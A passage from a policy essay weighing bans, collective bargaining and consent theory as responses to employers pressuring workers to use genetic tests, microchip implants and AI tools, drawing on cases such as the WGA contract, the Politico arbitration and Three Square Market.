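Employers had made the same case against the federal genetic law. In *Testimony of Burton J. Fishman*, Fishman (2007) spoke to a House subcommittee for a coalition that included the US Chamber of Commerce. Fishman said that more than 30 states already banned genetic discrimination, some for decades, and that no one had reported a case under those laws. The one famous incident involved Burlington Northern, a railway that secretly tested workers with carpal tunnel syndrome for a genetic tendency to develop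 it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued under disability law and the company settled for $2.2 million, so existing law seemed sufficient. The coalition still did not oppose the bill.

*GINA* (Alten, 2009) calls the law a "solution in search of a problem", though Alten did not think the problem was imaginary. The article opens with Terri Seargent, whose employer dismissed her a month after an outstanding review and a pay rise, once she had begun expensive treatment for a hereditary lung disorder. Alten argues that the law covers too much innocent conduct by employers and protects too few workers. For example, an employee might hand in a relative's death certificate to claim bereavement pay. If the cause of death has a known genetic marker, the payroll file now contains genetic information, and the employee may have a claim if the company later dismisses them. The statute excuses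 some inadvertent acquisition of such information, so the claim might well fail, but the employer would still have to defend it.

Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, agreed that there were few examples of genetic discrimination but still thought Congress was right to ban it. Employers had no settled practice to give up and few lawsuits to fear, so the law would be only a small burden on them. It might also prevent stigma against people with particular genes.

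Supporters of the law had also argued that discrimination was happening but its victims did not know why they had lost the job. Roberts was unimpressed, because people who do not know they are victims cannot sue under a new law either. The argument works better for a request ban, since workers usually know when an employer has asked them for something. (Burlington Northern, however, did not ask.)

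Acting early can also weaken a federal law. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Fourteenth Amendment, Congress can let people sue state governments for damages only if it has identified a pattern of unconstitutional conduct by states. Roberts expected the genetic law to fail that test, which would leave many state employees unable to recover damages. A state legislature regulating employers in its own state does not need to show such a pattern.

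These arguments are weak against a law on AI tools, because the surveys already show plenty of pressure to use them. But Yin's complaint does apply. A legislature that banned only the most outlandish AI mandates could claim to have dealt with the subject while most of the pressure still came from ratings and workload.

### No one can tell whether it worked

Roberts saw that it could be hard to tell whether the genetic law had worked, even long after the debate in Congress. The law would plainly have failed if employers began to discriminate widely and workers kept losing their lawsuits. But if discrimination never became common, no one would know whether the law had been "wildly successful or totally unnecessary".

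The difficulty is one of inference. Someone who sees no violations should update their beliefs like this:

new odds that the law deterred employers = old odds × (chance of no violations if it deterred them ÷ chance of no violations if none were interested)

Both chances are close to one, so the fraction is also close to one and the odds barely change. So supporters and sceptics can look at the same empty record for 20 years and each keep their original opinion.

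Evidence from states without the law could separate the two explanations, and the lack of compulsory chipping there favours the sceptics. Michigan is a particularly useful comparison because it had much the same political support for a ban as the states that passed one. Its House passed a ban by 104 votes to 2 in June 2020, according to MichiganVotes' *2020 House Bill 5672* (2020), but the bill went to a Senate committee and never became law. The comparison is imperfect because a national company may follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which would extend a law's effect to states that never passed it.

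The federal genetic law covers the whole country, so researchers who want to compare states have to use the state laws that came before it. *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (Miller and Tucker, 2015) uses 81,543 responses to national health surveys from 2000, 2005 and 2010 to compare changes in states that adopted different genetic privacy laws, allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends. Laws against genetic discrimination had no measurable effect on how many people took genetic tests for cancer risk. This is discouraging because Congress passed the federal law partly to make people less afraid of testing, which was one of its main reasons. But the study measured testing, not what employers did with the results, so it cannot show whether the laws prevented discrimination.

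Evidence from other countries could also help show whether the bans are useful. The Carnegie Council reports that implants are especially popular in Sweden, where people use them for gym access and train tickets. If Swedish employers came to expect workers to have them, the American bans would look more useful, though a fair comparison would have to account for the protections Swedish workers already have.

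An employer that wanted an implant's data but could not lawfully require one would presumably turn to a badge, a wristband or a phone app. If such devices spread faster in states with bans than in similar states without them, the bans probably stopped some employers from requiring implants. If the devices spread equally fast in both, employers probably preferred them to implants anyway.

Finally, employers sometimes say why they don't use a test. Fishman cited surveys by the American Management Association in which few employers sought genetic information or even understood it. Employers' lobbyists had a motive to claim this, so internal memos from companies that considered a test and dropped it would be better evidence. A memo that gave the law as the reason would be close to proof that the law had deterred that company.

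Supporters can reply that a legislature has to decide before the evidence is in. Roberts borrows a rule of thumb from the legal scholars Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein: act early when the possible harm is serious and acting imposes little burden. That rule can justify passing an implant law, but the years without incident afterwards don't prove that the approach works and should be copied for AI. A law on pressured AI use would at least be easier to judge, because pollsters already measure the pressure and researchers could see whether it fell in states that acted.

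### Early rules fix early guesses

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for what he calls permissionless innovation. He holds that people should be free to experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Under the alternative, the precautionary principle, developers must first show that an invention is safe. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer predicts that a society that follows that principle will have fewer and worse services, higher prices and slower growth. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) offers a milder reading, in which most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate" and few want to abolish existing laws or agencies.

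In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Thierer applied the argument to AI and asked Congress to consider pausing new AI rules. Lawfare adds that early regulation may entrench the firms best able to afford compliance, which would delay newcomers or keep them out.

The genetic laws show how legislating early can go wrong. Fishman told Congress that many of the first states to legislate had already had to amend their statutes because the science had advanced. According to Alten, employers and insurers also warned that the federal definition of a genetic test was broad enough to cover a cholesterol test. Washington's definition of a microchip may instead be too narrow. AI products change faster than genetic tests or microchips, and a statute that named chatbots in 2023 might not have covered the agents that many companies now use.

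Whether rules deter useful technology seems to depend on the kind of rule. In Miller and Tucker's data, laws requiring informed consent reduced genetic testing by about 0.45 percentage points. Only 0.54% of respondents had taken a test, so the effect is suspiciously large and its exact size may be unreliable. Testing appears to have fallen partly because hospitals offered fewer tests when they had to collect consent. Laws that gave people control over who else saw their results increased testing. A legislature worried about discouraging AI might therefore do better to restrict what employers do with usage data than to require another consent form.

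Thierer's argument is also mainly about the freedom to develop and sell new things. A law against pressuring staff to use a tool would not require a software company to ask anyone's permission, and willing workers could still use its products. Sceptics can answer that some workers discover a tool is useful only after a manager has made them try it.

One experiment gives that answer some support, because it suggests that social pressure can also discourage people from using AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers, one of whom later withdrew, through the online marketplace Upwork in July 2025 to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories. For each of 50 pictures, the worker chose a category and then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, the worker could keep the original choice or switch to the AI's. The job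 paid $10, and a human resources specialist's ratings would help decide who was invited to repeat it for $20.

Almog told a third of the workers that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose reliance was private switched on 30.5% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for those whose reliance was visible. Their final accuracy was also higher, at 79.1% compared with 76.4%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

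Almog also told half of the observed workers that the specialist already knew they had good records, but this made no difference. The workers' fears had some basis. When some of them returned and rated one another, they marked a person down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer, even though they could earn more by choosing accurate partners.

A sceptic would need more than this experiment to conclude that managers who urge staff to use AI are often correcting a bias against it, and that a request ban would stop them. No worker was as accurate alone as the AI, so relying on it usually helped, which is not true of much office work. Almog also did not test what happens when an employer says it wants people to use AI.

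The model behind the experiment gives employers a reason for caution. Suppose the AI is right with probability κ. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is below κ. If evaluators dislike reliance on AI, the worker switches only below κ − λ, where λ is the penalty for one more switch, measured in accuracy. With κ at 85% and λ at 10 points, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer even though the AI is more likely to be right. If evaluators reward reliance instead, λ is negative. At −10 points the threshold rises to 95%, so a worker who is 90% sure switches to the AI's answer even though it is less likely to be right. Accuracy falls in both cases. The experiment tested only the penalty, but performance reviews that give credit for AI use are an example of the reward.

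The freelancers did best when the evaluator could not see their AI use at all. A legal limit on data use that kept chatbot logs out of performance reviews would have roughly the same effect, so the experiment gives some support to this kind of law, even though it seems to favour the sceptics.

### Choosing the tools is management's job

If a chatbot is a tool like any other, an employer's ordinary power to choose tools covers it. In the United States, that power comes from at-will employment and the common law of agency, not from a single statute. An employer can normally dismiss an at-will employee who refuses a lawful instruction, and agency law requires people who act for someone else to follow that person's lawful instructions about the work. Control over methods is also part of the legal definition of an employee. In Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden (1992), the Supreme Court told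 courts to consider the hiring party's right to control "the manner and means" of the work, and listed the source of the tools among the relevant factors.

Sceptics can add that using AI is a choice and a skill, which makes it a less sympathetic case for protection than genes. Roberts describes how supporters of the genetic law repeatedly stressed that people do not choose their genes and cannot change them. Fishman's coalition accepted that employers should judge people on their ability to do the job, which genes do not determine. In a growing number of jobs, however, that ability includes using AI, and an employer that cannot favour people who are good with the tools may struggle to reward good work.

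An employer's right to choose tools still has limits. In most states, an employer may not fire people for refusing to break the law. Disability law may require it to offer a different tool to someone who cannot use the standard one, and religious objectors have a similar claim. In narrow circumstances, workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Federal labour law also protects most private-sector employees who protest together about working conditions, even if they have no union. Most of these rules exempt or protect particular people but leave the tool in place.

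Occasionally the law bans a tool outright. For decades, farm workers in California had to weed and thin crops with a hoe so short that they spent the day bent double. The state's safety agency declined to ban it because it considered only defective tools unsafe. In Carmona v. Division of Industrial Safety (1975), the California Supreme Court held that a tool can also be unsafe because of the way workers have to use it, and the agency then banned the hoe. Sceptics of early bans may like this example because the ban rested on medical evidence of back injuries, but supporters will notice how many workers were injured before it came.

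The better reply to the management argument is that a law can let employers choose the tools but restrict how they impose them. Federal wage rules already let employers leave training unpaid only if, among other conditions, attendance is voluntary, and it does not count as voluntary if employees are led to believe that they would lose their job or face worse working conditions by staying away. Under a similar test for AI, a company could order its staff to use a chatbot, but could not call the chatbot optional and then give lower ratings to those who declined. Some employers would respond by explicitly requiring the tool, which would give workers no more freedom than before but would let them know what they had to do.

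## The case for bargaining and procedure instead of bans

Supporters and opponents of implant bans argue about the device. A third camp, mostly labour lawyers and unions, thinks it matters more who decides whether to use it. An employer can dismiss a worker who objects to a chip, a tracking app or a chatbot, and the worker has little leverage. Banning one device leaves that imbalance in place for the next one. This camp would instead give workers a say in how employers introduce any new technology.

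### Why one worker cannot bargain alone

Turner (2020), in *Chipping Away at Workplace Privacy*, argues for bargaining and procedure instead of bans on workplace implants, starting from a gap in US privacy law. A worker who accepts a chip has consented, and so loses most claims for invasion of privacy. If an employer dismisses a worker for refusing, no one has invaded the worker's privacy, so the worker can sue only if a statute forbids the retaliation.

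Turner's example is Arias, who worked in California for the money-transfer company Intermex. The company required staff to install an app that tracked their phones, and a supervisor confirmed that it would also track them off duty. Arias accepted tracking during working hours but objected to it outside them, and she uninstalled the app. Intermex fired her a few weeks later. She sued, and the case settled out of court.

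Turner borrows an explanation from Pauline Kim, a legal scholar who studied drug testing at work. Kim calls workplace privacy a "local public good" because an employer's policy usually covers everyone on the site. Suppose 50 workers would each give up $200 a year to be rid of a tracking system worth $6,000 a year to their employer. Together they value its removal at $10,000 a year, so a deal could leave both sides better off. No single worker can make that deal with $200. Whoever complains first also takes the whole risk of dismissal, while the other 49 share any benefit. A union can make the offer for all of them and spread the cost.

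If the system were worth $15,000 to the employer, the same negotiation would probably allow it, perhaps with limits or extra pay. A ban would prohibit it in both cases. But bargaining might serve a worker who would give up $5,000 to avoid the system badly, because a union has to weigh that worker's objection against the wishes of 49 colleagues. A ban on compulsory implants protects that worker regardless of what the others want.

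Kim's argument fits monitoring better than it fits AI tool mandates. An employer can excuse one person from using a chatbot, as the University of Kentucky did with Durman, and keep the rule for everyone else. Workload pressure is more collective, because once most of a team uses AI and the manager has raised the targets, a personal exemption does not bring the old targets back.

Turner gives two examples of collective resistance working. An Australian minister suggested giving electric shocks to truck drivers whose eyes left the road, and a transport union quickly defeated the idea. After a union objected in Britain, the Daily Telegraph withdrew sensors that recorded whether journalists were at their desks. Both cases look more like public protest than bargaining, and embarrassment may largely explain why they succeeded. Turner also presents bargaining as perhaps the only way for workers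 to assert their privacy rights "short of outright bans" or an end to at-will employment, which suggests that bargaining is a fallback for workers who can't get a ban.

De Stefano, in *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order* (2026), argues more generally that rights each worker has to exercise alone are poorly suited to the workplace, because employers usually organise work for whole groups rather than give orders one worker at a time. Software now helps to set pay, shifts, evaluations and discipline, all of which unions have traditionally bargained over, and De Stefano insists that the employer still makes these decisions. Many European employers must consult workers' representatives before installing a camera, yet they often introduce far more intrusive software without consulting them.

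The people who argue most strongly for bargaining mostly want legislation as well. De Stefano wants bans alongside bargaining. He praises the EU's directive on platform work, which bans collecting data on the emotional state of app-based workers such as delivery riders, and thinks courts should read the same limits into data protection law for other workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls for "countervailing power" as part of a wider set of federal policies.

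### The screenwriters' clause

The best-known bargained rule on AI tools is itself a ban. The Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The studios had rejected the union's first proposals on AI and offered annual meetings about technology instead. Under the agreement that ended the strike, as released by WGA (2023), a company "may not require, as a condition of employment" that a writer use generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to produce scripts or similar material. Companies may still require programs that do not generate text, such as plagiarism detectors.

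Like Nevada's implant law, the clause covers only what an employer requires as a condition of employment. It does not mention requests, rewards or pressure. That is a serious gap in an industry where people work from project to project, because a producer who suggests ChatGPT to a reluctant writer and then hires someone else for the next series may not have broken the clause.

The agreement handles substitutes better. A company can't order a writer to prompt ChatGPT, but it can hand over a script that ChatGPT has written and order a rewrite. Rewrites normally pay less than original scripts, so companies could have used them to get around the clause cheaply. The guild prevented this by requiring the company to disclose that AI produced the script and to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts with no assigned material. An AI draft therefore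 saves the company little on the writer's fee. The AI script also does not count against the writer when the guild decides credits. A legislature probably wouldn't write the pay rule, because it depends on knowing how Hollywood pays for rewrites.

The agreement also restricts writers, who need the company's consent before using generative AI. Studios worry about whether they can copyright a script written partly with AI, and a request ban would not have covered writers' own use of it. Bargaining let both sides address their concerns in one document.

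The 2026 negotiations renewed the clause on required use for the first time and left it unchanged. WGA (2026) shows changes only to the paragraph that requires companies to meet the guild at least twice a year, at the guild's request, to discuss their use of AI. Companies must now also notify the guild in writing when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and discuss payment if the guild asks. According to WGA, the key focus of the talks was the guild's health fund. The new agreement runs until May 2030.

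The guild tells writers on its *Know Your Rights* page to contact it if a company asks them to use AI, and it can take a dispute to arbitration. No one appears to have reported an arbitration over this clause. As with the implant laws, the lack of reported cases could mean that studios are complying or that writers don't want to report a company they hope to work for again.

### An arbitration at Politico

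The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024, and the contract's AI protections have since been tested in arbitration. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

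During the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, Politico published AI-written live summaries high on its homepage without human editing. It also launched a tool that let subscribers generate 500-word policy reports citing its journalists' work. The union began filing grievances in August 2024. In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by failing to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight. The arbitrator also found that the company had left factual errors in the summaries uncorrected and that the reports contained "glaring errors".

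Agreeing on the remedy took several more months of talks. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, the company agreed to close the report tool and not to bring back the summaries. Wang (2025) outlines the same ruling in a short item for the labour-law blog OnLabor, but most of the published detail comes from the union, which won the case.

The withdrawal of two products is a larger effect than anyone has shown for an implant law. But the union waited about 15 months for a ruling, which came long after the convention had ended. The contract was supposed to give journalists a say before a tool was introduced, but in practice it gave them a remedy afterwards. The dispute was also about AI output published without journalists' involvement, rather than pressure on them to use AI in their own reporting.

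In mid-May 2025 the legal news service Law360 began requiring every story to pass through an AI tool that looks for bias, according to Practice Source's *Law360 mandates reporters use AI “bias” detection on all stories*. The newsroom's union, which represents more than 200 of its 350 staff, petitioned management in June to make the tool "completely voluntary". Even the screenwriters' clause might not have helped them, since it lets companies require programs that only check text.

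Having a union does not stop managers from applying pressure either. Local 34-UNITE HERE represents 3,933 clerical and technical workers at Yale University. Yale maintains that using AI is optional, but in the union's *Artificial University*, many members describe consistent pressure from managers to train on it and use it. The union accuses Yale of breaking a legal duty to involve its members in the roll-out. Non-union workers in the same position could not have cited such a duty.

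Other unions have bargained for a say in decisions about AI or for protection from layoffs. The hospital group Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed to bring workers' views into those decisions, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, quoted by the teachers' union AFT (2026), rules out layoffs of union-represented staff as a direct result of generative AI. Workers with that guarantee may still have to use the tool, but they have less reason to fear losing their jobs to it.

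### The German works council

German law gives workers a say in how they are monitored without requiring them to join a union. Staff may elect a works council to represent them in any workplace with at least five permanent employees who can vote. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the council has a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The employer needs either the council's agreement or, if they fail to agree, a decision from a conciliation committee with a neutral chair. The council can ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead without either.

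The right dates from 1972, although De Stefano describes it as a response to AI. A 2021 reform added a duty to inform the council about planned uses of AI and made it easier for the council to bring in an expert. The older right matters more because, since 1975, the Federal Labour Court has treated a device as "designed" to monitor if it is capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Almost any workplace software that records who did what can therefore fall under the rule. In 2018 the court applied it to an ordinary Excel spreadsheet that an employer used to record attendance.

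In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court ruled on how the right applied to ChatGPT. A company had published guidelines for using generative AI at work and let staff use ChatGPT in a browser, through private accounts. Its group works council asked the court to stop this and lost. The court found that the company could not monitor staff through ChatGPT, because it could not see who used it, for how long or for what. The guidelines did not need the council's consent either, because they dealt with how people did their work, which the employer may decide.

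The result would probably have been different if the company had bought accounts that logged each person's use. The German rule therefore covers the kind of token counts and chatbot logs that some American employers now use in performance reviews. A works council could agree to the software on condition that managers never see individual figures. The rule does much less about a manager who merely keeps suggesting ChatGPT, or about colleagues who finish sooner because they use it.

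Works councils are not set up automatically, and only about two in five private-sector employees in Germany have one. Council members can be outvoted or persuaded, and an employee who dislikes an agreement is normally still bound by it.

### What US employers have to bargain over

American workers have a similar right only if they have a union, and in 2024 just 5.9% of private-sector workers belonged to one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even in journalism, where unions have been active on AI, the Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* reports that only about one in six people employed at US news outlets was a union member in 2022. Another 41% said they would join if they could. This is a problem for the case for bargaining, which starts from the premise that workers have too little power, because bargaining works best for people who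 already have some.

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers with unionized staff to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The federal labour board decided in 1989 that this duty covered drug testing of current employees, and Turner infers that it would cover implants too. In 1997, the board applied the duty to hidden workplace cameras. A rule that disciplines staff for not using AI looks similar to drug tests and hidden cameras, because it changes what staff must do to keep their jobs.

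Employers have a stronger case against bargaining over AI when they present it as a business decision. In First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, although it did have to bargain over the effects on workers. An employer could argue that buying an AI system is a similar choice about the firm's direction, so the union could negotiate over retraining, workloads or severance pay, but not over whether to adopt the system. The boundary is still unclear for AI tools. Politico's contract avoided the problem by explicitly requiring bargaining before the company introduced a tool.

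The duty to bargain also doesn't require either side to agree. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its last offer, unless an existing contract prevents it. Some unions have given up the right to bargain over particular changes by accepting a broad clause on management's powers.

Employers can resist even earlier, by refusing to bargain over AI at all. In British Columbia, Canada, Crystal Braunwarth of the provincial labour federation said that employers were "just flat out refusing to bargain AI language" on the grounds that no one yet knew what AI was and it was moving too fast (Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*). Wyoming's legislators gave much the same reason for not banning implants. Braunwarth replied that her union, which represents about 10,000 film and theatre workers, already had a contract that defined AI. An Ontario arbitration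 ruling also showed employers resisting AI clauses, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

An American employer has no duty to negotiate with staff about technology if they have no union, though most workers still have the right to protest together. An employer that set up its own version of a works council might break the National Labor Relations Act, which forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation. Congress wrote that rule to stop companies from creating unions they controlled, but a committee that negotiates with management over working conditions may also count as a labour organisation.

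### Bargaining on top of a legal minimum

State legislatures have less choice between bans and bargaining than this debate implies, because federal law governs bargaining in most of the private sector. Wisconsin could ban compulsory implants, but it could not have ordered private employers to negotiate over them. States can also set minimum standards for all workers, even on subjects that unions bargain over, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts (1985). They have more power to regulate bargaining for public employees and farm workers, whom the federal law does not cover.

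The two approaches can therefore be combined. A statute could forbid employers to punish anyone for declining an optional AI tool, which would help the large majority of workers who have no union. Union contracts could then add terms that suit the trade, such as the screenwriters' pay rule or Politico's 60 days' notice. This legal minimum would also help unions, because they would no longer have to give something up to get it.

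Unions already act as if they want both legislation and bargaining. In October 2026, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) celebrated several new California laws it had backed, including one that requires a human to review disciplinary decisions made by AI. Littler, an employer-side law firm, notes in *Labor Organizing and AI* that CWA also supports bargaining over the introduction of AI.

A union may agree to waive a legal minimum, though. In their 2026 agreement, the screenwriters waived, "to the full extent permitted by law", a California law that requires employers to give workers a yearly notice of their rights. The companies had asked for the waiver, and promised in return to make their best efforts to give writers the state's notice when hiring them. The writers may have lost little, since guild members have other ways to learn about those rights. But a union under pressure over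 health insurance might give up a more important protection. A law on AI tools would need to specify whether a union can waive it.

### What would favour bargaining over a ban

Pollsters who survey workers about AI could begin by asking whether those workers have a union. Simply comparing union and non-union workers would mislead, because their jobs differ in many other ways. Economists studying wages have dealt with this by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won its election with those where it narrowly lost. If workers where the union won later reported less pressure to use AI, that would be good evidence that a collective say reduces the pressure.

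The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps a searchable inventory of union contract clauses on technology, which could help show how much the rules vary. If similar workplaces settled on very different rules, with some accepting mandatory tools in return for job security and others refusing them, a single ban would override choices that workers made for themselves. If nearly all of them chose something like the screenwriters' clause, a legislature could reasonably extend it to workers without a union.

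It would also help to know whether weak unions can win such clauses. The screenwriters got theirs after a five-month strike, which few other workers could sustain. Germany is a better test case because works councils there can use their rights without striking. Researchers could compare how often managers use individual AI logs in performance reviews at similar firms with and without councils. If the practice were just as common in both, the case for relying on procedure would be much weaker.

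## Can an employee freely agree?

The three camps disagree first about whether workers can freely agree to a chip or a chatbot. If workers can, a ban on asking them takes away a choice. If they mostly can't, a signed consent form does little to protect them, and they need either a rule against asking or someone who can refuse on their behalf.

### Threats, offers and entitlements

Most modern accounts of coercion start from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that coercion requires a threat. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than in the "normal and expected course of events" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers*). If the proposal only adds something good for those who accept, it is an offer. For example, "your money or your life" is a threat, and "work for me and I will pay you" is an offer.

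The difficulty is choosing the baseline, the situation to compare the proposal with. The normal course of events is often a poor baseline. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. In Nozick's own hard case, an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. The slave would be better off than on a normal day, yet few people would call the proposal a mere offer.

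Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline instead. A proposal coerces someone if it both leaves them no acceptable alternative to giving in and would make them worse off than they are entitled to be. Wertheimer also thought that different disputes could call for different baselines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*.

Suppose an insurance company wants a claims handler to use an AI assistant. The table applies Wertheimer's tests to five ways this could happen.

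| What happens | Is there an acceptable alternative? | Worse off than entitled? | Coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order: use it or lose your job | Often not, unless other jobs are easy to find | Not under at-will employment; yes if a statute protects refusal | Depends on the law |
| A request, with no consequence mentioned | Yes, if refusing is safe | Only if refusing brings a hidden penalty | Depends on what the manager would do |
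| A $500 bonus for users | Yes, the normal salary | No, unless the money comes out of pay already due | Usually not |
| A lost convenience: non-users fill in a slower form | Yes, while the form still works | Usually not | Usually not |
| A colleague's example: others use it and finish sooner | Depends on the targets | No one has proposed anything | No |

Under Nozick's everyday baseline, the order is clearly a threat, because the handler would normally have kept the job. Under Wertheimer's tests, it is coercive only if the handler is entitled to refuse and stay employed, and American at-will employment gives no such legal right. If the legislature bars employers from firing people for refusing AI, the same order becomes coercive on the day the law takes effect. A legislature therefore can't use these tests to decide whether to pass the law, because the dispute is about whether workers should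 have that entitlement.

Jennifer Rubin, an employment lawyer at Mintz, wrote in 2017 that when a supervisor asks an employee to volunteer for a chip, the natural answer is yes, at least from people who want to get ahead. Rubin warned employers that if an employee refused and later got a bad review, they would find it hard to show that the two were unrelated. Wasbin expected the same uncertainty to help the employer. Either way, people outside the company can't easily tell a harmless request from a veiled threat, which is the main reason some implant laws ban requests.

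A bonus can also hide a threat. Philosophers call a proposal that combines an offer with a threat a "throffer". If the insurer pays AI users $500 from a new budget, the claims handler loses nothing by declining. If it takes away everyone's usual $500 bonus and returns it only to AI users, the payslips look the same, but a handler who declines loses money they had come to expect. After a few years, going without the bonus becomes the normal course of events, and paying it to AI users starts to look like an offer. Performance reviews that reward AI use could come to look like offers in the same way.

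Employees can refuse a convenient technology without harm only if the older method still works. Ramasastry (2007), in *Outlawing Employer Requirements that Workers Get RFID Chip Implants*, mentions commentators who wanted any company offering services through implanted chips to accept swipe cards too. A similar rule for AI would require employers to keep the slower, non-AI method available.

A colleague's example is not coercive under either theory, because no one has made a proposal. Other philosophers look at the whole group. G. A. Cohen argued that each worker might be free to leave the working class, but that workers were collectively unfree because they could not all leave. Likewise, one claims handler may be able to decline the AI because colleagues absorb the extra work, but if everyone declined, the team would miss its targets.

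### The argument that consent at work is never free

Supporters' strongest claim is that no worker can freely consent to anything an employer asks. They argue that consent is free only if a person can refuse without serious loss, and losing a job is a serious loss for most people. An employer can dismiss a worker who refuses and, in most of the United States, need not give a reason. On this view, a worker can never safely refuse.

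The idea that free consent requires a tolerable way to refuse is hard to dispute, though people will disagree about how large a loss is serious. Losing a job is a serious loss for most workers, but how serious varies a good deal. A programmer with two other offers can risk annoying a manager much more easily than a warehouse worker with rent due. In the United States, losing a job often means losing health insurance too.

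The weakest step is from what an employer can do to what a worker can safely do. Most employers could dismiss someone for refusing a chip, but many wouldn't. The argument can survive this, because even a small risk may be enough to make people agree. Suppose a worker would pay $1,000 to avoid an implant and would lose $25,000 by losing the job. A worker who cares only about the expected cost should refuse only when:

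chance of dismissal < value of refusing ÷ cost of losing the job = $1,000 ÷ $25,000 = 4%

A worker who sees a 5% chance of being dismissed for refusing agrees, even if the manager has never thought of dismissing anyone. If the worker could find another job quickly and would lose only $5,000, they would refuse unless they put the chance above 20%. This supports the conclusion that consent is less free the more a worker needs the job and the less they trust the employer, which is a weaker claim than that employees can never freely agree.

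The standard objection is that this argument would void every employment contract. People accept jobs, overtime and transfers because they need the money, so if need invalidates consent, they have not agreed to any of these. Philosophers had a similar dispute about wages. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) tried to show that some job offers are coercive without relying on a moral baseline. An offer would be coercive if workers would strongly prefer some other feasible situation and owners of capital were keeping them from it. Lawrence Alexander replied that workers would always prefer owners to give them the capital for nothing. Since owners decline to do so, nearly every wage offer would be coercive, and the word would no longer distinguish bad offers from acceptable ones.

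Ramasastry answers that the law can treat some subjects differently. An implant affects privacy and the body in a way that other job conditions do not, so a legislature may decide that employers should not ask for one, even if the employee's consent would be fully voluntary. Minimum-wage and safety laws already work this way. This answer meets the objection, but the case for the ban now depends on how important the subject is. Someone proposing a similar law for chatbots would have to explain why drafting letters with one belongs in the same category as implants and unsafe machines.

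Ramasastry also mentions timing, which may be more useful for AI. Employers can suddenly impose a new condition on existing employees. An applicant who dislikes the terms can often look elsewhere, but an employee of ten years may have bought a house nearby and learned skills that only this employer wants. A legislature could therefore treat consent to a mid-job change as less reliable than consent at hiring, without invalidating any employment contracts. Many workers now under pressure to use AI took their jobs before it was available.

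### Half the staff at Three Square Market

Three Square Market, a vending-technology company in River Falls, Wisconsin, is the best-known case of employees deciding whether to accept a chip. On 1 August 2017 it held a "chip party" for staff who wanted an implant, and it paid for the chips, which cost $300 each. Baenen (2017), in *Wisconsin company holds 'chip party' to microchip workers*, reported that 41 of the company's 85 employees agreed.

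Many accounts, including Kertscher (2023), say instead that 50 of 80 employees took a chip. That figure may come from before the event. A week before the event, the chief executive, Todd Westby, said that more than 50 of the 80 people at headquarters had agreed to take one (Francis and Jarvis, 2017, *Tech company workers agree to have microchips implanted in their hands*). If both counts are right, some people agreed but did not take a chip on the day.

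Sceptics of bans can point to the 44 employees who declined a chip. They were more than half the staff, and they turned down a project that the chief executive was promoting to the national press. One of them, the marketing executive Katie Langer, told Baenen that she wanted to know more about the long-term health effects and did not rule out a chip later. The technology site Basic Thinking reported that staff who declined could have the chip in a ring or bracelet instead. If that is right, they had an acceptable alternative. So many refusals would be hard to explain if consent at work were never free.

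Supporters can reply that the refusals show only that those 44 people felt able to refuse, not why the other 41 agreed. All 41 may have wanted a chip, or 11 of them may have gone along to please the boss. There were some reasons to go along. The company hoped to sell chip technology, so every chipped employee helped with the marketing. Westby's brother and brother-in-law held two of the top jobs, and the director of sales had been his son's football coach, according to The Hustle's *Meet the Minnesota family*. In a firm like that, a junior employee might have hesitated to decline.

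The programme grew for at least a year. By August 2018 about 80 of 250 employees had chips, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Slashdot's *This Company Embeds Microchips in Its Employees, and They Love It*. The company's president knew of only two people who had their chips removed, both when they left the company. The share with chips had fallen from 48% to 32%, perhaps because newcomers felt freer to decline, but the 250 may include people who worked elsewhere.

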